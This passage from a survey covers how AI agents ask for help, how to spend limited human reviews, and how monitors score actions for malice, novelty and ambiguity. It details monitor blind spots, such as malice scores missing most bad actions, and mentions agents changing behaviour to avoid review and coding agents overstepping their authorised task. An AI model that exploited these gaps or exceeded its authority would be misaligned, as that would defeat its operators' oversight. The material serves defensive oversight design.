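Until E happens, the gloomy model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no evidence can favour the true model over it. With β high enough, the agent probably never stops considering the gloomy model. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

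Nobody has to describe E in advance. In the burrito problem, if the mentor never uses poison, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either, even if the operator never lists the poisons. But the pessimism required may be extreme. If w(E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first should help, since it raises the weight of the true model and therefore w(E). The theorem covers harmless and useful events as well as bad ones, so an agent this cautious will tend to leave all kinds of innovation to the mentor.

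Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls towards 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice as much reward, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

These results require the agent's models to include the true world and the mentor's real behaviour. E must be simple enough for the world-models to represent. The safety result is useful only if the mentor won't cause the catastrophe, and the mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. The proofs give no limit on how long the agent takes to become nearly independent, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

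Cohen and Hutter point out a risk in having a mentor watch the agent and step in instead. A person might never stumble into a complicated series of actions that ends in disaster, yet might fail to recognise the series when an agent carries it out. This favours queries over audits, because people answering a query only have to say what they would do, while auditors have to spot what is wrong with something they would never have done.

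### Keeping the total chance of catastrophe low

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the set of world-models with a measure of similarity. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. The payoff, μ, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of avoiding it in T steps is the product:

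μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so the low average error that most learning theory aims for isn't enough here. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and want total regret to approach 0 as the number of steps, T, grows. An agent with low regret can still be unsafe if its mentor is careless. They think high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

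The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to carry an answer over to a new case. The assumption that makes this possible is called local generalisation. If m(x) is what the mentor would do with input x, then for any other input x′:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

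Copying what the mentor did in a similar case is therefore almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If L is 0.5 and the two cases are 0.02 apart, copying reduces safety by at most one percentage point.

Even with this assumption, an agent can't always stay safe by asking few questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

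The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

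The result is much better if the mentor's policy, the rule that gives an action for every input, belongs to a known and fairly simple class. The class has to be one that a learner could master in an ordinary setting where no mistake is fatal. (Technically, it needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and inputs that don't concentrate too heavily in one place. Both dimensions measure how freely the policies in the class can combine different answers.)

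The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, which it lowers when the policy's action differs from the mentor's. At each step it picks a policy at random according to the weights and checks which action that policy would take. If the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action, the algorithm asks the mentor what to do. An agent that had asked about old branches many times, and had always been told "delete the local copies", would ask again before deleting a remote one.

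The agent also asks with a small probability at every step, even when the input is familiar. These random questions keep mistakes rare, while the questions about unfamiliar inputs limit the harm from each mistake. Under these conditions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach 0 as T grows.

### Actions that can't be undone

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. But an agent is also supposed to do useful work, and its actions affect which situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that earn rewards in a world where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent after a failure.

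They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which before it chooses. Under some earlier definitions of regret, an agent that chose the bad action would still count as a success, because it could have done no better afterwards. The 2025 paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and may choose the other action, so the agent's regret can grow at every step after a bad first choice.

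The algorithm still follows a default policy in familiar situations and asks about unfamiliar ones. Since it never uses the payoffs, the earlier guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Under one such definition, a catastrophe occurs when the agent ends up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. An agent that avoids this ends up in situations about as good as the mentor's, and the average difference between their rewards approaches 0.

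Plaut and colleagues show that, ignoring constant factors, the number of questions an agent asks in T steps grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table gives the resulting share of steps on which the agent asks.

| Dimensions (n) | Share of 1 million steps | Share of 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
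| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The agent has to ask about enough situations to cover the whole space, and that number grows very quickly with each added dimension. The figures are upper limits, so a real agent may need far fewer questions. The agent in the model also starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that a set of examples collected beforehand could improve the bounds significantly, which is encouraging for agents built on language models.

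The agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly. This is comparable to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. How close two situations are depends on how similar their risks are. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to put them far apart. Ambiguous instructions make this harder. Two users may use the same words to ask an agent to clean up old branches but want different things, so the measure must account for whatever distinguishes the users, such as their teams' habits.

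A mentor may also be too expensive or absent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. If the inputs keep coming from one fixed source, its average regret can approach 0 while it prioritizes avoiding irreparable errors. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

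The proofs that involve a mentor also assume that the mentor's answers reflect what the mentor would actually do, but a tired reviewer may click "approve" without looking. The proofs apply only to an agent that runs the algorithm as written, so a language model that has merely learned to ask occasional questions has no such guarantee, even if it has no harmful goals.

### A falling rate is not a daily limit

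In learning theory, a sublinear number of questions means that the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks toward zero over time. The total can still grow without limit, and the agent may ask most of its questions early.

The team in the opening example, which can review 50 of its agents' 10,000 daily actions, would notice this quickly. Suppose the agents learn from one another's questions and ask exactly T^(3/4) questions in total over T actions, as in the one-dimensional row of the table. They ask 1,000 questions on the first day, twenty times the budget, and still ask about 240 a day after 100 days. Demand falls to 50 a day after about 139 years, which is longer than the team can wait. Any fixed daily budget is eventually enough, because it covers a constant share of the actions while the share that needs a question keeps shrinking.

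A fixed total doesn't solve the problem either. The learner in the bar with 20 customers asks at most 379 questions, but a program that handles thousands of cases a day could ask them all on the first morning. In these models, the mentor answers immediately, no matter how many questions came before. If the team's agents have to wait for answers, their work stops while the questions pile up. If they go ahead without answers, they are no longer following the algorithm, so the theorems' safety guarantees no longer apply.

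### Predicting the answer instead of asking

In the discussion under Arbital's page on task AGI, Christiano expected the demand for human time to grow exponentially, not just a hundredfold. A person making a long-term decision would want help from other AI systems, which would in turn need people to make more long-term decisions. His alternative was the agent that usually predicts the human's answer instead of asking. He called it a pseudo-genie, after Bostrom's word "genie" for a task AGI. If it asked a person only 1% of its questions, the team's 1,000 questions on the first day would become about 10.

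Christiano argued that if a genie that always asks is safe, the pseudo-genie made from it can fail catastrophically only when it predicts an answer wrongly. He went further and claimed that, as long as the human behaves sensibly, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. It doesn't take a subtle understanding of human values to predict that people won't give orders that get them killed. He expected most wrong predictions to lead to ordinary, regrettable mistakes, and not to a machine that intelligently pursues goals of its own. (He set aside one exception, an AI that makes strange predictions because it thinks it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human.)

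Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weaker claim. He thought that if a genie could predict its orders reliably and completely, turning it into a pseudo-genie would take much less work than building the genie had. But he didn't expect most genies worth building to predict reliably at the most critical moments. He also pointed out that a person who has actually answered the last 99 questions may respond differently from one who has answered none.

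Small errors could also add up. Suppose a human would say something important in at least one of 100 rounds of instructions. The best prediction for any single round is that the human won't say it, but leaving it out of all 100 could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would see by the hundredth round that the remark was overdue. Yudkowsky thought that wouldn't help if there were no last round and things got gradually worse over a million rounds. A pseudo-genie could avoid the simplest version of the problem by drawing its predicted answers at random in proportion to their probability, instead of always choosing the most likely one.

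Yudkowsky's other example is harder to deal with. A human can look inside ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white ones. The human finds this mistake ridiculous, but the prediction was reasonable given what the AI had seen. Yudkowsky sees cases like this as the reason to keep people involved.

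Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works much like a pseudo-genie, asking at random with a small probability and otherwise acting on its prediction of the mentor. It also always asks about unfamiliar inputs. This extra rule wouldn't help with the tenth barrel, which looks the same as the other nine from outside. The algorithm would discover that the balls were white only if it happened to ask about that barrel at random.

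## How should a fixed number of human reviews be spent?

The theorems about asking for help give the number of questions an agent must ask to reach a given level of safety. A team with a few reviewers instead has a fixed number of reviews and has to decide which actions to review.

### The top of the list

The simplest method is to score every action and review the B highest-scoring ones, where B is the review budget. The Bth-highest score becomes the threshold. With 10,000 actions and 100 reviews a day, an action has to score in the top 1% to reach a person. The threshold changes from day to day, depending on what else the agents do.

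The team can only sort a whole day's actions once the day is over, and by then most of them have run. To stop actions before they run, it has to set a threshold in advance, such as the score that 1% of last week's actions exceeded. The number of actions above the threshold will then vary. If the agents start on unusual work and 3% of their actions exceed it, 300 actions will need review and the team can only review 100.

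Suppose the operator would reject 50 of the 10,000 actions after seeing them all. Ten of the 50 look malicious, 20 involve ambiguous instructions and 20 are unfamiliar. The monitor scores actions by how malicious they look, and reviewers check the top 100. These include eight of the ten malicious-looking actions, but the monitor ranks the other 40 bad actions no better than chance. The remaining 92 reviews go to the 9,990 actions other than those ten, so each of the 40 has a 0.92% chance of being reviewed, and reviewers see about 0.4 of them on average. Even if reviewers recognise every bad action they see, they catch about 8.4 of the 50, a false-negative rate of 83%.

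Reviewing 100 actions at random would catch 0.5 bad ones on average. Choosing them by malice score catches nearly 17 times as many but still misses five bad actions out of six. Doubling the budget to 200 reviews would raise the number of bad actions caught to only about 10.8, even if the team caught all ten malicious-looking ones.

How much this matters depends on the damage each action does. If all 50 actions do equal damage, the reviewers prevent about a sixth of it. If each malicious-looking action costs $10,000 and each of the others costs $500, they prevent two-thirds of the damage. Shah and colleagues' focus on misalignment makes more sense when malicious-looking actions do much more damage than the others.

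### What one review is worth

Let p be the probability that an action is unacceptable for any reason, L the loss if an unacceptable action goes ahead, and h the chance that a reviewer who looks at it catches it. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, a bad action gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss is p × (1 − h) × L. The review saves the difference:

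value of a review = p × h × L

If the team can buy as many reviews as it likes at a cost of c each, it should review every action for which p × h × L is greater than c. If it can do only B reviews, it should choose the B actions with the highest values of p × h × L, leaving out any below c. When more than B actions are above c, the cutoff rises to a level that only B actions meet. Economists call this cutoff a shadow price. It is higher than c because reviewing one action means not reviewing another. On a day when fewer than B actions are above c, the cutoff is c and some reviews go unused.

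The table gives invented figures for four actions.

| Action | p | L | h | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the structure of a live database | 2% | $50,000 | 0.5 | $500 |
| Delete old remote branches | 10% | $5,000 | 0.8 | $400 |
| Run an oddly disguised command in a test folder | 60% | $200 | 0.9 | $108 |
| Email a supplier from a new address | 30% | $100 | 0.9 | $27 |

If a review costs $20, all four are worth doing. If the team can do only two, it should review the database and the branches at any price between $108 and $400. If it ranked the actions by p alone, it would choose the disguised command and the email instead.

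If the team ranks actions by p alone, the monitor only has to put them in the right order. Once the team multiplies p by a loss, the size of p matters too. A monitor that scores the database change 1 out of 10 and the disguised command 9 out of 10 has them in the right order, but its scores imply that the command is nine times as likely to be bad when it is really 30 times as likely.

The value of h depends on timing as well as on the reviewer's skill. If an action has already run and nobody can undo it, h is 0 however obvious the mistake. A team limited by reviewer time rather than by the number of reviews should rank actions by value per minute. If reviewing the database change takes 50 minutes and reviewing the disguised command takes two, the database review saves $10 a minute and the command review saves $54. Reviewers also sometimes reject good actions, and a fuller formula would subtract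 the expected cost of those rejections. It would also account for agents that change their behaviour to avoid review, which the simple version ignores by treating p as fixed.

### Why the most suspicious action may not need a person

The formula assumes that unreviewed actions go ahead. If the monitor can also block actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does, it can often deal with the most suspicious ones without a human review. Let D be the loss from blocking an acceptable action. Without a review, the system can allow or block each action, whichever has the lower expected loss, so the expected loss is the smaller of p × L and (1 − p) × D. A reviewer who is always right prevents all of that loss.

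If L and D are both $100, reviewing an action that is 95% likely to be bad saves only $5 on average, because the system would have blocked it anyway. Reviewing one that is 50% likely to be bad saves $50. If L is $10,000 and D is $100, reviews are worth most when p is about 1%, where blocking and allowing are equally costly. With these losses, a team that reviewed the most suspicious actions first would mostly confirm blocks the monitor could have made without review.

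Social media platforms typically remove posts that score above an upper threshold, keep those below a lower one and send the rest to human reviewers, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Lykouris and Weng argue that being near the borderline isn't enough to justify a review, because a type of post that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible may deserve one more than a type whose harm is always close to zero.

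*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a rule for dividing tasks among decision-makers, human or machine, who must each handle a fixed share. The best policy takes each decision-maker's expected accuracy on a task, subtracts a fixed amount for that decision-maker's limited time, and gives the task to whoever has the highest result. With one machine and one human who can take 1% of the tasks, the human should get the 1% on which the human's advantage is largest, even if the human is better at every task.

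The penalty on human review doesn't have to be known in advance. In the algorithm that Wu and colleagues use, a counter for this human would rise by 0.99 whenever the human got a task and fall by 0.01 whenever the machine did, without going below zero. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of the counter from the human's expected accuracy, so after a run of human reviews, the next task is less likely to go to the human. This controls the long-run share of tasks the human reviews but doesn't strictly cap the number in a single day. Wu and colleagues also assume that the right answer becomes known after every prediction, which is seldom true of an agent's unreviewed actions.

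### Which reviewer should get which case

Research on "learning to defer" studies programs that decide whether to answer each case themselves or hand it to a person. Early methods handed over whatever the program was unsure about, but the person may find the same cases hard. Later methods also estimate how likely the person is to be right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that these methods are still impractical if one expert is the best at everything, because the program would send that expert every case.

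They tested a method that keeps within workload limits on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, based on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flags suspicious applications, and a second model and nine simulated fraud analysts divide the alerts between them. The system estimates how likely each application is to be fraudulent and how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, which amounts to estimating h for every analyst and case. It then searches for the best way to assign a whole batch without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The second model is trained on all the alerts, including those that would normally go to analysts, because otherwise it would do badly when analysts were away.

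In the main version of the test, missing a fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. If a missed fraud counts as 1, errors at the lower of two alert rates cost 4.58 per 100 alerts with the second model alone, 4.0 when alerts were shared out at random, and 3.4 with the new method. Across six versions with different costs and alert rates, the new method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat an existing learning-to-defer method in five versions, but did no better than random sharing in the sixth. Its estimates of which analyst would be right were worse than guessing in the sixth version, but also in one of the other five.

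These gains are useful but modest. The analysts handled about nine-tenths of the alerts in every case, so the method mainly chose which person reviewed each alert. It also couldn't help with frauds that the alert model had missed. Similarly, no choice of reviewer would help with the roughly 42 bad actions that the malice score ranks outside the top 100.

Alves and colleagues needed only one analyst's decision for each past alert, but they assumed that the true answer was known for every alert. A bank may discover a fraud later from an unpaid debt, but an operator may never hear about a badly judged deletion that nobody reviewed.

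### When reviews form a queue

A daily budget is a simplification, because some actions can wait until tomorrow, with some loss from the delay. Lykouris and Weng model that loss for content moderation. They note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. In their model, a program decides whether to keep or remove each new post, whether to add it to a queue for human review, and which waiting post a reviewer should see next. A harmful post does damage in every period until someone removes it or people stop looking at it.

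Sending every post to a reviewer fails quickly. In one example, a post arrives every period and a reviewer needs two periods on average to check it. Suppose each post matters for 100 periods. After 100 periods, about 50 posts are waiting, so a new post will wait about 100 periods, too long for its review to be useful. Sending no posts also does badly, since reviewers could have checked half of them in time. A fixed threshold can be just as bad as sending none, because in the worst case every post falls below it and the reviewers have nothing to do.

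Their rule adds a post to the queue when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected harm per period if the program's decision stands, ℓ is the number of periods for which the post matters, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a weight that the designers choose. The product r × ℓ takes the place of p × L, and a longer queue raises the value it must reach for the post to be added. If β is 0.1, r is 0.5 and ℓ is 100, the rule adds the post if five or fewer similar posts are waiting.

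Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with a benchmark that has the same reviewers but no delay in reviewing the posts it sends them. If posts matter for 100 times as long, the worst-case excess harm over this benchmark grows about 100-fold when people check everything or nothing, but the guaranteed limit on excess harm under the queue rule grows only about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right (h = 1).

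*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. A model answers each question 20 times, and the system takes the most common answer and counts how many of the 20 agree with it. It then either gives that answer to the user or sends the question to a queue of experts, who are assumed to be always right. The best policy sends the question if the expected penalty for an error exceeds the combined penalties for using an expert's time and lengthening the queue.

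In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for using an expert's time and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts can finish one question in 35% of rounds. Without a queue, an answer would be worth checking if it had more than a 25% chance of being wrong. With the queue, the formulas give a threshold of at least 31%, even when no questions are waiting. In the final round, the threshold rises from 31% with an empty queue to 91% with seven questions waiting. Policies that ignored the queue generally did much worse, except when the experts could answer every question immediately.

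No rule of this kind can make up for a severe shortage of reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which studies AI systems that become less reliable over time, identifies a point beyond which no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly. Suppose a team's standards require 150 reviews a day and its reviewers can do 100. After 20 days, the backlog will be 1,000 actions, whatever order the team reviews them in. The team has to find more reviewers, lower its standards or give the agents less work.

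### Learning only from the cases people review

All these rules need an estimate of p, and much of the evidence for it comes from earlier reviews. Lykouris and Weng show how this can go wrong on a platform that carries text posts and videos. Half the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but a video matters for only 1/96 as long as a text post. The program starts with good information about text posts and none about videos. The queue of text posts stays longer than the queue of videos, so reviewers always see text posts first and almost certainly never see a video. With no evidence that videos are harmful, the program leaves them all up.

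The proposed remedy is a separate priority queue that holds one post at a time. A post can enter it if the program has not yet learned whether to keep or remove posts of that type. The reviewer's decision may do little to reduce the harm from that post, but it improves decisions about later posts.

Saketos and colleagues address a related problem. Suppose a language model is right half the time when 12 of its 20 answers agree, and experts have checked two such answers. There is a one in four chance that both were right. If they were, a policy that relied on the average would estimate the accuracy at 100%, accept every later answer of this kind and receive no more evidence about them.

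Their algorithm instead uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the evidence. In a run of 100,000 questions, two right answers out of two support a lower limit of only about 0.1%, so answers of that kind still go to the experts when the queue is short. With the costs in their experiments, the algorithm always starts accepting such answers without review after 39 right answers in a row. In the worst case, 100 times as many questions lead to roughly ten times the excess cost over a policy that knew the accuracies from the start.

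Another policy treats the rate of agreement as the rate of accuracy, so 90% agreement means 90% accuracy. In tests with two small Qwen language models, it did fairly well on mathematics problems, where agreement was a useful guide. On a set of medical questions, accuracy barely changed with agreement until all 20 answers agreed, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On those questions, the policy's excess cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning algorithm. Because the experts were assumed to be perfect, this excess comes entirely from misjudging p.

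Estimating h also takes experts' time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) limits how often a system consults its experts during training, when it already has the right answers and needs to learn which expert gives them. The method consults at most one expert per example, and is more likely to consult one when the rules still under consideration disagree. With less than 40% of the queries, it matched the accuracy of consulting every expert. This saves experts' time before the system goes into use, but doesn't limit how many cases it sends to people afterwards.

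The team with 10,000 actions a day could easily make the same mistake as the video platform. In 30 days, its reviewers would confirm about 240 bad actions that looked malicious and 11 that didn't. If the team retrained its monitor on those records, 96% of the bad examples would look malicious, compared with 20% of all bad actions. The new monitor might well rank bad actions that don't look malicious even lower. Reviewing some actions at random would give a more representative sample, but ten random reviews a day would find only about three bad actions in two months.

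## Can a suspicion score capture novelty and ambiguity?

Random reviews would give the team's monitor a few examples of bad actions that don't look malicious, but the team still has to decide what the score should measure. A malice score would miss most bad actions that are unfamiliar or ambiguous. A score for the chance that the operator would object could in principle cover malice, novelty and ambiguity. The evidence so far suggests that monitors can produce a useful score of this kind but are bad at judging what the operator meant.

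### Three things to measure

A malice score is an estimate of

P(harmful intent | what the monitor can see)

This score can be low even for an action that someone ought to stop. Suppose one action in 10,000 has harmful intent behind it. A malicious agent takes an overly powerful cloud role in half of its actions, and a well-meaning agent does so in 1% of them. When the monitor sees an agent take the role, the probability of harmful intent rises fiftyfold, but only to about 0.5%. The action would still rank high, since most others score lower. Deleting old branches would not rank high, because a malicious agent is hardly more likely to do it than a well-meaning one, so the score stays near 0.01%.

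The simplest measure of an action's novelty is its distance from the nearest approved action. Another is the density of approved actions around it, which is low when few of them are similar. The two measures can differ. If an operator has approved an action only once, and has approved nothing else like it, a repeat of that action has a distance of zero but lies in a region of low density.

Ambiguity is the spread of probability over the possible readings of an instruction. The usual measure is entropy, in bits:

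H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of reading i. If "clean up old branches" means the local branches with probability 0.6 and the remote ones with probability 0.4, H is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two readings. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, H would be 0.08 bits. Readings that lead to the same action should count as one. For example, "last month" may mean September or the past 30 days, but these count as one reading if the same branches qualify either way.

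Research on classifiers that may decline to answer has long distinguished novelty from ambiguity. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty rejection as declining a case that is too unlike the training examples. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the classifier can't recover the right answer from the input, either because the same input can have different right answers or because the classifier can't represent the true rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses both terms in much the same way.

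Hendrickx and colleagues also compare ways of building the part that declines to make a prediction. A separate filter sees only the input and compares it with past examples, so it typically catches novelty but not ambiguity. To catch ambiguity, it usually needs some information from the classifier, such as a confidence score. An outside monitor for an agent has a similar problem. It could notice from the commands alone that nobody had ever deleted a remote branch, but to notice that the instruction had two readings, it would have to interpret the instruction itself or get a reliable report from the agent.

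### Which uncertainty can more data remove?

Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's knowledge, which more data or a better model can fill. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data itself, and in language it includes phrases with more than one meaning. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual formula, which for a group of models amounts to this:

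entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between the models

The average entropy is the aleatoric part and the disagreement is the epistemic part. Suppose a monitor consists of two models that read the instruction about branches. If both give 60% to local and 40% to remote, the total is 0.97 bits, all of it aleatoric. If one is certain of local and the other of remote, their average is 50–50 and the total is 1 bit, all of it epistemic. The totals are nearly the same, but more examples would help only in the second case, by showing which model was wrong. In the first case, another 10,000 examples might only confirm that 60% of users mean their local branches.

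The uncertainty that textbooks call aleatoric, or irreducible, is irreducible for an agent that has to act now, but an agent that can ask the user would remove it with one question. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, takes up an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the standard division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down for this reason. Data about the user might also reduce the uncertainty, for instance if it shows that they have never wanted an agent to touch a remote repository.

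The operator can also remove ambiguity in advance by writing down the limits of a task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on matching scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. It went beyond its task in 17.1% of scenarios without the statement and in none with it. They treat the zero as a warning about tests that spell out the limits, because an agent that obeys written limits may still be unable to infer unwritten ones.

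### What is a question worth?

Entropy measures how unclear an instruction is, but whether the agent should interrupt someone about it also depends on the losses. Suppose that wrongly deleting the remote branches carries a loss of 100, wrongly leaving them a loss of 5, and asking a loss of 1.

| What the agent does | Loss if the user meant local (60%) | Loss if the user meant remote (40%) | Expected loss |
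|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the remote branches | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Leaves the remote branches alone | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Asks first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should ask. The malice score is close to zero in all three rows, so it gives no hint of this.

The value of information is the expected loss of the best action without an answer, minus the expected loss with one. Here it is 2 − 0 = 2. Asking adds a loss of 1, so the net gain is 1. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies it to agents that must choose between asking and acting.

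Asking saves 59 for an agent that would otherwise delete the remote branches, but only 1 for an agent that would otherwise leave them alone, so the narrow reading has already removed most of the value of asking. If the user were busy and a question counted as a loss of 3, the agent should take the narrow reading and mention afterwards that the remote branches are still there. Conservatism can therefore reduce the number of questions as well as the harm, provided that some reading is harmless and loses little if it is wrong. Often there is no such reading, as when an agent has to pay one of two suppliers with the same name. At the same 60–40 odds, if paying the wrong supplier loses 100, the agent's best guess has an expected loss of 40 and asking saves 39.

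An agent that reads an instruction narrowly and gets a good result may not have noticed that the instruction was ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five tasks whose instructions contained verbs with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize". None of the models pointed out the ambiguity in any of the five tasks. Some did no damage because they happened to choose the safer meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck".

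The most ambiguous instruction isn't always the one most worth asking about. Let q be the probability that the user meant the remote branches. Deleting them has an expected loss of 100(1 − q) and leaving them has an expected loss of 5q, so asking is best when q is between 20% and 99%. When q is 40%, the ambiguity is 0.97 bits and an answer is worth 2. When q is 95%, the ambiguity is 0.29 bits but an answer is worth 4.75, because the agent is close to deleting the branches, which would mean a loss of 100 if the user didn't mean them. An agent that prioritized the most ambiguous instructions would ask about the 40% case first, even though that answer is worth less.

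*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's real goal. *Rational Clarification* instead uses the expected improvement in the task minus a penalty for asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar rule with fixed confidence thresholds in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, and its lead was largest when that penalty was high. Even matching them is useful, because the rule avoids the trial runs needed to tune a threshold for every kind of task.

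*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns this idea into a test. It gives an agent a planning problem with some facts missing, and a solver calculates how much worse the plan could be without each fact. The test includes facts that would not change the plan, so an agent that asks about everything wastes questions. For agents on real systems, the losses are harder to estimate, and they may not affect behaviour as they should. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that signs of high stakes, such as a shared or live system, barely made coding agents less likely to act on an unclear instruction.

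An audit can only partly replace asking what the user meant. A security reviewer who sees that the agent is about to delete the remote branches can block the deletion, which cuts the expected loss from 60 to 2. The remaining 2 stays unless the reviewer can find out what the user meant. In the case of the two suppliers, the reviewer has no better idea than the agent which one to pay.

### One score for whether the operator would object

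A team could train its monitor to estimate

P(operator would object | instruction, action, context)

This probability would be 0.6 for the deletion of the remote branches and close to 1 for the theft of a password. It is the p in the formula for the value of a review. The monitor could still use signs of malice, novelty and ambiguity as evidence, and it would learn from past decisions how much each one matters. For example, it might learn that a new brand of paint is rarely a problem but a new recipient for the customer list often is. The team would get one ranking for its one review budget. It also wouldn't have to decide whether an agent that took too much power was hostile or careless, since the operator would object either way.

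This is the right target for deciding which actions to review, but it is difficult to learn because objections are rare. Even with 100 random reviews a day, the team with 50 bad actions in 10,000 would need about five and a half years to collect 1,000 objections. The team can invent examples to fill the gap, but then it has to think of the problems in advance, as with the poisons in the burritos.

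The score may also fail on actions unlike any that operators have judged. A program fitted to past objections won't necessarily give such an action a high score, and may confidently give it a low one. A separate measure of novelty would help only if it could detect these actions.

Even an accurate score doesn't show the reason for it. A score of 0.6 might mean that an instruction has two readings, that an agent seems to be following an attacker's orders, or that nobody knows what a new tool does. The right response is to ask the user in the first case, call a security specialist in the second, and test the tool somewhere safe in the third. Matsnev similarly argues that an agent's low confidence in its next step may mean that the step is hard, in which case the agent should go carefully, or that the request is unclear, in which case it should ask. A team could address this problem by having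 the monitor report a reason with each score, then using the score to decide what to review first and the reason to decide who reviews it.

### Detecting what is new

Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs measure something other than unfamiliarity. Most of their tests use image classifiers. They report how often a method gives a new picture a higher novelty score than a familiar one, where a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

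Some methods measure distance. The classifier turns each picture into a list of features, f(x), and the method finds how far this is from the centre of the nearest known class, μ, after allowing for the normal variation in the features, Σ:

d(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method scored 0.537. The classifier had learned to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share. A monitor that had learned to tell routine commands from attacks might similarly treat deleting a remote branch as close to deleting a local one, because the difference had never mattered for spotting attacks.

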